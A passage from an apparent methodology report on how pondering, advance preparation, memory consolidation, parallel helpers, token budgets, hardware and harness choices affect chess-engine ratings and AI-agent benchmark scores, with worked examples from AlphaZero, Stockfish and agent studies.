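The time saved by pondering also depends on the opponent. Hyatt, who posts as bob, pointed out that a weak opponent's moves are harder to predict. An opponent that also ponders leaves less time for pondering, because it often replies immediately. Crafty guessed nearly 60% of the replies in one game against Houdini, but Hyatt assumed that Houdini had answered instantly in half of those cases, so he estimated that pondering saved 30% of Crafty's time. If both programs ponder equally well, neither gains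 rating points from it.

The number of processor cores may also affect the gain from pondering. *Once more*, a 2020 test of the engine Brainfish, found a gain of about 65 points on one core and 101 on four. The engine was about as strong on two cores with pondering as on four without it.

If two programs share a single core, the one that is pondering takes up to half of the other's computing time. A match between a program that ponders and one that does not would then overstate the gain from pondering, because the second program also gets weaker. If both ponder, each has half a core all the time instead of a whole core on its own turn, and wastes some of that time on wrong guesses about the opponent's move. Hair avoided this problem by leaving two of his computer's four cores free.

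Splitting the cores can still be worthwhile on large machines. Going from 16 cores to 32 speeds up a search by a factor of 1.4 by the formula Laskos used, less than the 1.7 from pondering. Two engines on a 32-core computer may therefore play better with 16 cores each and pondering than if they take turns using all 32.

### Guessing ahead in agents

Agents have several ways of working outside the measured turn. The usual measurements show them to different degrees.

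| Work | When | Tokens in the answering run | Time from question to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the next step | While a tool, user or opponent responds | Included only if wrong guesses count | Becomes shorter |
| Preparing on the material | Before the question | Not included | Not included |
| Reorganising notes | Between sessions | Not included | Not included |
| Running helper agents in parallel | During the answer | Included only if every helper counts | Shows only the slowest chain of work |
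| Thinking while the world changes | During the task | Included | Included, unless the test stops its clock |

The total cost includes all of this work if the evaluator counts every model call, not just those in the answering run.

Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, had language models ponder at chess, meaning that they worked on replies during the opponent's turn. While GPT-5 was choosing a move at high reasoning effort, a quicker, low-effort call to the same model guessed three likely moves, and the waiting player began working on a reply to each. One of the guesses was right 54.7% of the time, which shortened play by an average of 19.5%. The system discarded all work on wrong guesses because it had no equivalent of a hash table to store it in.

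The method does not change which move the player would choose, so it saves time but adds no strength. It does use more tokens. If guessing takes almost no time, the formulas in *Speculative Actions* for a long game simplify to:

time saved = p/(1+p)

extra tokens = k − (k+1) × p/(1+p)

With three different guesses and a 0.547 chance that one of them is right, the system would save 35% of an ordinary game's time but use about 2.6 times as many tokens. The measured time saving was smaller, partly because a correct guess helps little if the next move is easy. Ye, Ahuja and colleagues reduced the extra token use by pursuing only guesses that a predictor rated more likely right than wrong.

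Outside games, acting on a wrong guess can do damage, for example by placing an order. The system in *Speculate with Memory* therefore starts an action early only if the action reads information without changing anything. Because of these early reads, the test's logs may contain page visits that the agent itself never requested.

### Preparing before the question

An assistant often has the relevant material, such as a programmer's code, long before anyone asks about it. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could use this time to reason in advance. They split maths problems into a description and a question. In one problem, Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four counters from a stack, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The question is how many stack sizes up to 2,024 let Bob force a win. Before seeing the question, a model can work out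 which stack sizes favour Bob. It writes down such inferences and later uses these notes to answer with less computation.

On school and competition problems, models that prepared before the question arrived needed about a fifth as many tokens afterward to match the accuracy of unprepared models. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on the school problems and 18% on the competition problems. Preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the description, just as pondering works best against a predictable opponent. On school problems with a large token budget after the question, unprepared models did slightly better, perhaps because the prepared models' notes were distracting.

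When ten questions were asked about each description, preparation cut the average cost per question by a factor of up to 2.5. This calculation priced tokens generated after the question at ten times those generated before it, because fast responses cost more to provide. Suppose preparation cuts the tokens generated after the question from 1,000 to 200, and the weighted cost falls from 10,000 to 4,000. Preparation must then have used 2,000 tokens per question. The total has risen from 1,000 to 2,200 tokens, so the system does more computation even though it costs less for a company whose users are waiting.

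### Reorganising notes between sessions

Some agents also rework their stored notes between sessions. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a process in which a model reads an agent's notes with up to 100 transcripts of past sessions and writes a new set of notes, merging duplicates and replacing outdated entries. Each run, called a "dream", takes from minutes to a few hours. Anthropic charges for the tokens at the normal rate but records them under the dream, so an evaluator who adds up only the tokens from later sessions will miss them.

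According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the process can run on a schedule and update the notes automatically. An agent may therefore change during an evaluation that lasts several days. The original notes stay intact, so an evaluator can run the same tasks with the old and new notes and measure the difference. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), which presents a trained version of this process, argues that working offline lets a system draw on many sessions at once, whereas systems that update notes during a task can use only the current session.

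Fang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *LightMem*, counted such work separately. Their system writes short notes on a user's conversations as they happen and merges related notes later, while offline. They report that it used up to 106 times fewer tokens than rival memory systems counting only the first stage, and up to 38 times fewer counting both. The two figures come from different settings. The table compares LightMem in three settings with MemoryOS, the rival that used the most tokens, using GPT-4o mini. The reductions are calculated from the published token counts, which cover building the notes but not answering questions.

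| Share of text kept | Tokens, first stage | Tokens, offline stage | Saving, first stage only | Saving, both stages | Accuracy before and after offline stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30,800 | 47,000 | 97 times | 38 times | 64.3%, 64.7% |
| 60% | 35,100 | 57,200 | 85 times | 32 times | 67.8%, 65.4% |
| 70% | 28,300 | 83,400 | 106 times | 27 times | 68.6%, 67.1% |

Of the three settings, the one that used the fewest tokens in the first stage used the most overall. The offline stage accounted for more than half of the tokens in every setting but did not clearly improve accuracy. The changes in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance.

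### Helpers that work in parallel

If ten helper agents work at the same time for a minute, the system does ten minutes of computation in one minute of elapsed time. A token count for the main agent alone leaves out nearly all of it.

Helpers can also change whose ability the score reflects. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) tested agents on a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps. In one version, the main agent could not use the apps directly and had to go through a helper for each app. Teams with Llama 4 Maverick in both roles solved 8.5% of the tasks, and teams with Claude 4 Sonnet in both roles solved 29.3%. The two mixed teams solved 16.2% and 18.3%. Because a stronger helper can roughly double a weak main agent's score, a report should name the models in both roles.

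More parallel work does not always raise an agent's score. When Froger and colleagues let a single agent make several tool calls at once, it finished sooner and used fewer tokens, but its score did not improve. Adding helpers to Claude 4 Sonnet did not raise its score for a given number of tokens either.

### When the world does not wait

In most agent tests, the environment does not change while the model thinks. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) calls such environments synchronous, as opposed to real-time environments, which keep changing. *ARE* (2025), which describes the software behind Gaia2, gives VendingBench as an example of a synchronous environment. Its simulated time moves forward only when the agent acts, so the agent can think for any length of time without missing a customer.

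In the Gaia2 benchmark, time keeps passing while the agent reasons. In one task, the agent has to message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes. Extra reasoning helped GPT-5 on tasks that require a long series of actions, but made it too slow for tasks with deadlines.

| GPT-5 reasoning effort | Tasks with many actions | Tasks with deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
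| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

Froger and colleagues then repeated the deadline tasks without counting the time the model took to write. GPT-5's score at high effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 8.1% to 26.7%, which put GPT-5 ahead. The scores that include writing time support claims about how the services performed at the time, while the scores that exclude it are better evidence of what the models could do on faster hardware.

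An agent can partly avoid this problem by planning and acting in parallel. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye et al., 2025) introduces three games that move on after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the agent has chosen a move. An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 with 32,000 tokens per step, but 0.05 with 4,000. Another system ran two models at once, one planning at length while the other chose moves from the latest position and the unfinished plan. Its score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 for the same reduction in tokens.

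The games' token limit sets how long each step lasts but does not cap the total computation. When a step lasts 8,000 tokens and the model that chooses the moves has a budget of 2,000, the two models can write up to 10,000 tokens between them because they run in parallel. The comparison therefore shows what parallel thinking adds in the same amount of time, but some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

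### How to count the work

Leaving preparation out of the count makes a system look more efficient than it is, as happens with LightMem when only its first stage is counted. But forbidding preparation understates a system built to work between requests. For example, a coding assistant that has had access to a company's software for weeks would have to start the test from nothing, a state its users never see. A ban is more reasonable when the claim is a comparison between systems, as in CCRL's matches without pondering, provided that every system loses about as much from it.

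For other claims, evaluators should allow computation outside the measured turn and count it. The count should start when the system first gets access to the test material, such as a chess position, a set of files or a conversation history. It should cover everything the system computes from then until its last answer, including wrong guesses, background jobs and work done by helpers. It should exclude training and notes from unrelated earlier tasks.

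When several questions share the same preparation, the evaluator can divide its cost among them:

cost per question = P/N + q

Here P is the computation used for preparation, N is the number of questions about the same material, and q is the computation needed to answer one question after preparation. If a question takes q₀ without preparation, preparing reduces total computation once N exceeds P/(q₀ − q).

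*Reproducing LightMem* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares LightMem with two methods that need no language-model calls in advance: giving the model all of the user's past messages, and retrieving the ten that seem most relevant. In its best setting, LightMem used 119,880 tokens to build its notes and 660 to answer each question. The table uses the paper's numbers to show the average number of tokens per question under the formula.

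| Questions per history | All messages | Retrieved messages | LightMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,840 | 1,030 | 120,540 |
| 10 | 18,840 | 1,030 | 12,648 |
| 100 | 18,840 | 1,030 | 1,859 |
| 1,000 | 18,840 | 1,030 | 780 |

Including preparation, LightMem's total cost matches that of reading all the messages after 7 questions, but matches that of retrieval only after about 324. LightMem answered 70.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.3% for retrieval and 60.8% for reading all the messages, so some users may accept the higher cost for a possible gain in accuracy.

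N should be the number of questions the test asks about the same material. This benchmark supplies a separate history for each question, so N is 1 and LightMem uses about 117 times as many tokens as retrieval. A developer whose users ask hundreds of questions about one history can reasonably report a lower ratio, as long as they state the N they assumed.

Tokens from a small model usually cost less than tokens from a large one, so the report should count each model's tokens separately. It should also give the time from question to answer, since a shorter wait may be the main reason for preparing in advance.

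## Time, hardware and spending limits

After deciding which computation to count, an evaluator has to decide how much to allow. In chess the limit is set in minutes, but a fast computer can do more calculation in a minute than a slow one.

### How CCRL makes computers equivalent

CCRL's testers use their own computers, so each of them times a reference program and adjusts the time limit to match. Under the older rules, the reference program was Crafty 19.17. The main list allowed 40 moves in 40 minutes on a computer that finished Crafty's built-in speed test in 48 seconds. For any other computer, the rule was:

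minutes for 40 moves = 40 × (test time in seconds) / 48

A computer that took 55 seconds to run the Crafty benchmark got 40 × 55/48 = 45.8 minutes, which the tester rounded to 46. The fastest computer on CCRL's internal list at the time took 28 seconds, which gives about 23 minutes, and one forum user's Pentium 4 took 68 seconds, which gives about 57. Everyone had to run the same compiled copy of Crafty, because another version might have been slightly faster or slower.

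CCRL now uses Stockfish 10 as the reference program and an Intel i7-4770K as the standard processor. According to Ferdy's post *CCRL Blitz conditions*, the blitz limit has been two minutes plus one second per move on that processor since January 2020, and CCRL's May 2026 blitz list gives the same limit. Because the limit is defined on the standard processor, newer computers save the testers time without giving the engines more calculation.

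The adjustment is exact only for the reference program. A computer that runs Stockfish 10 twice as fast as the standard one may run another engine three times as fast. Stockfish 10 doesn't use a neural network, but most of today's strongest engines do, so the adjustment may be less accurate for them. The inaccuracy matters little within a match, since both engines can run on the same computer.

SSDF named the hardware beside each rating instead of adjusting its time limit. In about 1995, it estimated that doubling a computer's clock speed added 70 points to a program's rating. By that estimate, playing on the 55-second computer without extra time would have lowered a program's rating by about 14 points.

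SSDF's figures show why clock speed is a poor measure of how fast a PC runs chess programs. SSDF put the difference between its faster 486 PCs (50 to 66 MHz) and its slower ones (25 to 33 MHz) at only 35 to 40 points, although the clock speed had doubled. If doubling the speed of a program is worth 70 points, the faster PCs ran chess programs only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. SSDF noted that memory, cache and motherboard design also affect performance. Timing a reference program takes all of these into account.

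The gain from a doubling has not stayed at 70 points either, so testers cannot correct for hardware by adding a fixed number of points. One forum user estimated a gain of 63 points in blitz for engines without neural networks and less for newer ones (*When PC double speed how do we calculate the Elo Gained?*). Laskos's estimates, given earlier, ranged from 150 points in extremely fast games to 35 in slow ones. Stockfish's developers found that 20% more time in very fast games added 38 points to version 7 but only about 25 to version 15.

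### Time odds

Testers can also measure how much extra time the weaker program needs to match the stronger one. Chess players call this handicap time odds. Stockfish's developers ran this test with versions 14 and 17. Version 17 had 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move in the fast games, and 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move in the slower ones.

| Version 14's time compared with version 17's | Version 17's lead, fast games (Elo) | Version 17's lead, slower games (Elo) |
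|---|---|---|
| Equal | 165 | 164 |
| 4 times | 42 | 88 |
| 6 times | 7 | 63 |
| 8 times | −18 | 46 |

Version 14 needed about 6 times as much time to match version 17 in the fast games and about 16 times as much in the slower ones. The published results only go up to 8 times as much time, so the figure of 16 appears to be an extrapolation.

With equal time, version 17 led version 14 by about 165 points in both the fast and the slower games. The increase from 6 to 16 arose because extra time helped version 14 less in the slower games. Quadrupling its time added 124 points in the fast games but only 76 in the slower ones, so version 14 needed more doublings to close the same gap.

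Time odds can be easier to interpret than ratings because they depend less on the openings. When the developers repeated the fast games from a different set of openings, version 17's lead over version 14 with equal time fell from 165 points to 108. With either set, version 14 needed between five and seven times as much time to match version 17.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

In December 2017, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish 8 in a 100-game match, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports the conditions. Stockfish used 64 threads (parallel strands of its search) and a 1 GB hash table. AlphaZero ran on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Both programs had one minute per move, and neither searched during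 its opponent's turn.

Silver and colleagues said they had chosen these settings to match computer chess tournaments. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, disagreed in a statement that Doggers published in *AlphaZero Chess*. Stockfish normally spends extra time on critical moves, which a fixed minute per move prevents. Romstad added that the version was a year old, that nobody had tested it much with so many threads, and that the hash table was far too small for that many threads. Stockfish searched about 70 million positions per second, or 4.2 billion per move, and a table of roughly a billion bytes could hold only a small fraction of those positions.

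Other critics pointed out that Stockfish had no opening book or endgame tablebases. *Stockfish in a Straitjacket?* (2018), a post on the blog Chess for All Ages, collects the objections and also criticizes DeepMind for releasing only ten of the games.

AlphaZero's score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. By one estimate in the blog post, the latest Stockfish was over 40 points stronger than version 8 in fast games. Six-piece tablebases added about 16 points to version 8, also in fast games. Together, these two gains would explain little more than half of the lead. But nobody had measured how much the fixed minute per move or the small hash table weakened Stockfish under the match conditions, so the critics had good reason to ask for another match.

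DeepMind had used 5,000 TPUs to generate AlphaZero's training games, but AlphaZero used only four in its match against Stockfish. Stockfish ran on 64 threads, far more than a laptop has. Some complaints about the hardware were therefore wrong, such as the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura's claim that AlphaZero was using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on the equivalent of a laptop.

DeepMind published a second, longer match in *Science* in December 2018. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reports the hardware, time limit and results. The Chessprogramming wiki lists Stockfish's hash table and tablebase settings for this match, which according to the wiki followed those of the 2016 TCEC final.

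| | Match announced in 2017 | Match published in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads | 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Stockfish's tablebases | None reported | Six-piece |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |
| Time for each side | One minute per move | Three hours, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
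| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
| Lead by the Elo formula | 100 | 52 |

Press accounts of these conditions conflict. For example, *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* (Albert Silver, 2018) gives the first hash table as 32 MB instead of 1 GB. It also describes the second result as roughly the same as the first, with a performance of 104 Elo points, but a score of 57.45% corresponds to a lead of 52 points.

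Chance alone is unlikely to explain why AlphaZero's lead halved. Allowing for the margin of error, the lead was about 67 to 134 rating points in the first match and 44 to 60 in the second. Better conditions for Stockfish are a plausible reason, but AlphaZero had also been updated and the games were longer. Strong programs tend to draw more often in longer games, which reduces rating differences.

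AlphaZero also won a match against a development version of Stockfish from January 2018. When Stockfish used the opening book described earlier, AlphaZero had to randomise its opening moves slightly to avoid repeating games, and it lost some games as a result. Matthew Lai of DeepMind, quoted in Chess for All Ages' *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (2019), said that critics would have found a bad line in any book, so DeepMind picked one generated by Stockfish.

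*AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reports another set of matches, in which AlphaZero had less time than Stockfish. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as much time as AlphaZero.

These results settled the main complaint about the first match by showing that AlphaZero did not need a badly configured opponent to win. The time-odds matches also limit how much its hardware can explain, because giving AlphaZero a tenth of the time is much like running it on a machine a tenth as fast. The TPUs could account for the win only if they gave AlphaZero more than a tenfold advantage.

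The matches between AlphaZero and Stockfish could not show which program was stronger on equal hardware, because AlphaZero was designed for TPUs, which Stockfish could not use. Silver and colleagues compared the speed of one TPU to that of a Titan V graphics card, but no graphics card has an exact equivalent in processor cores. Testers could have matched the two machines by price or electricity use, but the two methods might have given different handicaps. Matching them by positions searched would have made little sense, since AlphaZero examined about 60,000 per second and Stockfish about 60 million.

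The result therefore supports a claim about two complete systems, each on the hardware it was built for, but it is weaker evidence about which search method is better. It also doesn't cover later opponents such as Stockfish 10, which had just come out when the *Science* paper appeared. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, thought Stockfish 10 might do better.

### Token budgets and reasoning effort

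Evaluators can limit an agent's tokens, reasoning effort, attempts, running time, hardware or spending. Two agents with the same limit on one of these may still differ greatly in the others.

Tokens are the most common unit, but evaluators count them differently. Some count only the tokens the model writes, while others also count those it reads. This matters for agents because the harness resends much of the record to the model at every step. Models also differ in how much they write. In leaderboard runs on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. A limit suited to Opus 5 could have cut off many of Sonnet 5's runs.

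Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, with labels such as "low", "high" and "max". These labels do not specify an amount of computation, and one developer's "high" need not match another's. Changing the setting can have a large effect on a single model's performance. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well models choose AI research experiments, ran Claude Opus 5 at three effort settings. In a fourth condition, the model had to keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Opus 5 made better use of the computing power for experiments in the conditions where it wrote more tokens.

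In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) tested how much the usual token limits lower scores. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the same harness, with compaction and far larger token budgets than usual. The budgets cover everything the model read and wrote. The gains are averages over the six models, measured from the top of the usual budget range.

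| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 473,000 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 932,000 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

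The usual budget seems large enough for the first three tests, at least in this harness, but far too small for the other two. The gains on those two varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

McFadyen and colleagues also looked at two cybersecurity tests with even larger token budgets. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably because the later steps were too hard for it, while Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off after completing most of them.

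McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as "still improving" if its score was rising by at least one point per tenfold increase in budget. They calculated this rate by dividing the gain from the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀(2), so a gain of about 0.3 points from that doubling was enough. The label shows that a score is a lower bound, but not that the model's maximum score is much higher.

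Small budgets can also hide how much newer models have improved on older ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. A test with a low limit would have missed part of the newer models' advantage, so a safety assessment based on it could underestimate their capabilities.

### Clock time and machine resources

When an evaluation has a time limit, an agent's score depends partly on how quickly the developer's servers respond. Anthropic has noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because its servers are slower when they are busy, though it has not measured this formally. Terminal-Bench 4.0 avoids most of the problem by allowing eight hours for every task, a limit that leading models rarely reach.

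The computer that the agent works on also affects the score. The model runs on the developer's servers, but the agent compiles programs, installs software and runs tests in a closed environment with fixed memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends how much memory and processing power to provide for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six settings, from a limit of exactly the recommended amounts to no limit.

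At the strictest setting, the system shut down a task's environment as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount of resources, even briefly. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of tasks at this setting and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than at the strictest setting.

Most of that gain came from the agent solving tasks with methods that needed more memory, not from preventing crashes. When Anthropic raised the limit to three times the recommended amount, the error rate fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate did not measurably change, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the error rate fell by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4 points.

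In one task, the agent has to fit a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-science software, which uses up the memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. A tight limit therefore favours models that use little memory, while a generous one favours models that make good use of powerful tools. Both abilities are reasonable to test, but the same models may rank differently under each limit.

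The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems, each run ten times. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of each resource and a higher limit at which the system shuts the task down. It also advises readers to distrust leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched these settings.

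Chance can produce differences of the same size. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. Even on matching computers, one attempt per task is therefore not enough to compare agents reliably.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses Anthropic's method to set time, memory and processing power. Terminal-Bench now treats any change to these resources as a new major version and requires evaluators to run the agents again. CCRL can extend the time limit on a slower computer, but extra time doesn't help an agent that has run out of memory.

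### Repeated attempts and cost per success

Repeated attempts can make an unreliable agent useful. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 8%, all ten attempts fail with probability 0.92^10, or about 43%, so at least one succeeds 57% of the time. If each attempt costs c and the user stops at the first success, the average cost is:

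cost per success = c/p

If each attempt costs 4 dollars and succeeds 8% of the time, running attempts one at a time until one succeeds costs 4/0.08 = 50 dollars on average. Running ten attempts at once costs 40 dollars and succeeds 57% of the time, so each solved task costs about 71 dollars. The user gets an answer sooner but pays for attempts that turn out to be unnecessary.

Both formulas can mislead when p is an average over many tasks. An agent with an 8% chance on every task will solve about 57% of them in ten attempts each, while an agent that always solves the same 8% of tasks and never solves the rest will still solve only 8%. Both average 8% on a single attempt, so evaluators need to repeat each task to tell the two agents apart.

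The formulas also assume that recognising a success is free. An attacker knows when they have broken into a system, but a patient can't easily tell which of ten medical answers is right. If an expert charges 10 dollars to check each answer, the cost per success in the example rises from 50 dollars to 175 dollars (14/0.08).

McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of feedback on correctness by letting models submit up to 999 answers in a single run. In one condition, the harness reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On FrontierMath, the gains were 7.5 and 5.3, a difference that may be due to chance.

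Even the scores without feedback are generous, because a task counted as solved if any submitted answer was correct, and a user would have to pick out that answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most tests. A claim about the most an attacker could achieve can reasonably use the best of many attempts, but a claim about a product should use the answer the customer would receive.

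Money comes closest to a common unit, since evaluators can add up the cost of tokens, computers, helper agents and human checking. *TasteVal* therefore also plots its results against total spending, including the cost of the models that wrote the code and monitored the runs. But prices change, and a developer may charge more or less than its model costs to run. A report that gives costs should also give the date, the prices and the number of tokens, so that readers can recalculate the costs later.

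### Scores at several budgets

An evaluator can avoid choosing a single budget by plotting the score against the amount spent. One set of long runs is enough for the whole curve. The evaluator records how many tokens each run had used when it first solved its task, then calculates for each budget t:

score at t = (runs that had solved their task by t) / (all runs)

Unlike a single result, the curve shows whether a higher limit would probably have raised the score and whether the ranking of two systems depends on the budget. AlphaZero beat Stockfish with a tenth of Stockfish's time but lost with a thirtieth, so one match at either setting would not have shown that the winner depended on the time limit.

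Different parts of the curve of score against budget support different claims. Claims about the most a model can do require scores at the highest budgets. Scores at the lowest budgets show what someone with little money could do, which matters for judging how widely people could misuse the model. Claims about a product depend on scores at the amount customers would actually spend. Comparing two systems requires scores for both at the same budgets over a wide range.

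A curve calculated this way can never fall, because a run keeps its credit after its first correct answer. The curve therefore doesn't show when a model replaces a good answer with a worse one, as some models did on HealthBench. The method also assumes that an agent with a budget of 10 million tokens would act the same way as it would in the first 10 million tokens of a 100 million token budget. An agent that knows its limit may hurry or choose a method that uses fewer tokens, so evaluators should check a few points on the curve with separate runs at lower limits.

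## The harness and the set of tools

Some tools can do the whole task for the model. Suppose an evaluator gives a language model a command line with internet access and asks it to play chess. The model could install Stockfish, enter each position and play whatever move Stockfish returns. The rating would measure Stockfish's chess ability, and the games would show only that the model can install and run a program. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, published in August 2025, engines like Stockfish would beat every frontier language model.

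What the rating measures depends on what the model may use.

| The model may use | The rating mainly reflects |
|---|---|
| The position as text | The model's own chess, including its knowledge of the rules |
| The position and a list of legal moves | Its choice among moves it knows to be legal |
| A command line without internet access | Its ability to write a chess engine during the test |
| A command line with internet access | The engine it installs |

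Each condition can support some claim. Giving the model a chess engine makes sense for someone who only wants strong moves, or for an evaluator who wants to know the best chess a user could get from the model. But this condition is nearly useless for comparing models, because two models that both install Stockfish will play about equally well.

### How contests and benchmarks restrict tools

Chess contests for language models usually prevent substitution by banning tools. Google launched one such contest, Game Arena, in August 2025 with Kaggle, its platform for data-science competitions. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that models in the first chess tournament received text and could not use outside software or see a list of legal moves. A model that tried an illegal move had three retries before it forfeited the game, and each move had a 60-minute limit. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list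 published* quotes the organisers describing the ranking matches as "no tools, no move validation", with more than 40 matches per pair of models. In February 2026, Kelly (2026) announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that the contest would add poker and the party game Werewolf.

A ban on tools leaves open many choices about the contest's harness, which Google DeepMind's *Game Arena* documents. The prompt can include or omit the legal moves and the earlier moves of the game. The harness can sample one move from the model, or sample several and play the most frequent. After an illegal move, it can prompt the model again with or without an explanation of which rule the move broke. Two contests "without tools" could therefore give the same model different ratings.

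*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) gave models three actions: viewing the board, listing the legal moves and making a move. Even with the legal moves available, many models could not finish a game against an opponent that moved at random. Reasoning models lost 24% of their games because they failed to give a valid command, compared with 72% for models without extended reasoning. For these weaker models, the test mostly measured whether they could operate the harness. The strongest model rated, OpenAI's o3 at low effort, reached about 758 Elo against a chess engine set to various strengths.

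Language models have become much stronger at chess since then. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes a model trained for chess that reached a rating of 2697, more than 450 points ahead of one frontier model and more than 600 ahead of another. That rating is on a different scale from o3's, so the two can't be compared directly. The chess model gained 915 points over seven rounds of training that distilled the results of search into its weights. Banning engines during the game does not remove what a model has already learned from search, just as deleting an opening book would not remove AlphaZero's knowledge of openings.

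Chess Arena, a small site where models play each other, ties each rating to a declared model, provider and harness. Declaring the permitted tools is optional, although readers could use that entry to learn whether a chess engine was choosing the moves.

Substitution is harder to notice in other fields. If one research agent can search a better collection of papers than its rival, it may win without being better at research. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by supplying standard tools for 11 sets of scientific tasks. In the literature tasks, agents can search the same collection of papers, limited to those published before a cut-off date. In the coding tasks, they get the same notebook for running programs. The leaderboard also records which tools each agent used and what it cost to run.

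### Three models in three harnesses

The harness affects how well a model works even when the basic tools are the same. Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured this effect in a controlled experiment for *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (May 2026). They ran each of three models in each of three harnesses on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice per combination, with a limit of 50 steps per task.

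- The minimal harness kept the full record of earlier steps, described every available tool at length and passed on raw error messages. It did not retry failed tool calls.
- The improved harness used compaction, showed only the relevant tools with short descriptions, and retried failed calls up to three times.
- The full harness added a check after every step, looked for repeated actions and could return the agent to an earlier state.

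The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, in squared percentage points.

| Harness | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 55.0 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 58.5 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 63.5 | 65.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across harnesses | 12.17 | 29.56 | 13.72 | |

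The variance in scores averaged 18.48 across harnesses and 2.37 across models, a ratio of 7.8. Moving from the minimal to the full harness raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the other two models' scores by 8.5 points each. Within any one harness, the best and worst models were at most 5 points apart.

Zhang and colleagues also compared how each pair of models ranked in each pair of harnesses. The ranking reversed in six of nine comparisons. For example, GPT-5.4 beat GLM-5.1 by 2.5 points in the minimal harness but lost by 2 points in the full one.

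The total variance of the nine scores has three parts:

total variance = model + harness + interaction

Both averages above include the interaction between harness and model, which arises because a change of harness helps some models more than others. Separating it out gives about 16.7 for the harness, 0.6 for the model and 1.8 for the interaction. Most of the harness effect was therefore shared by all three models. The interaction was much smaller than the harness effect but three times the model effect, which is why the ranking was so unstable.

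The transcripts suggest how the better harnesses helped. With the minimal harness, agents often found a plausible repair but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something else in the program. The full harness caught failed edits and useless test commands before agents submitted their work.

### Why the ratio does not generalise

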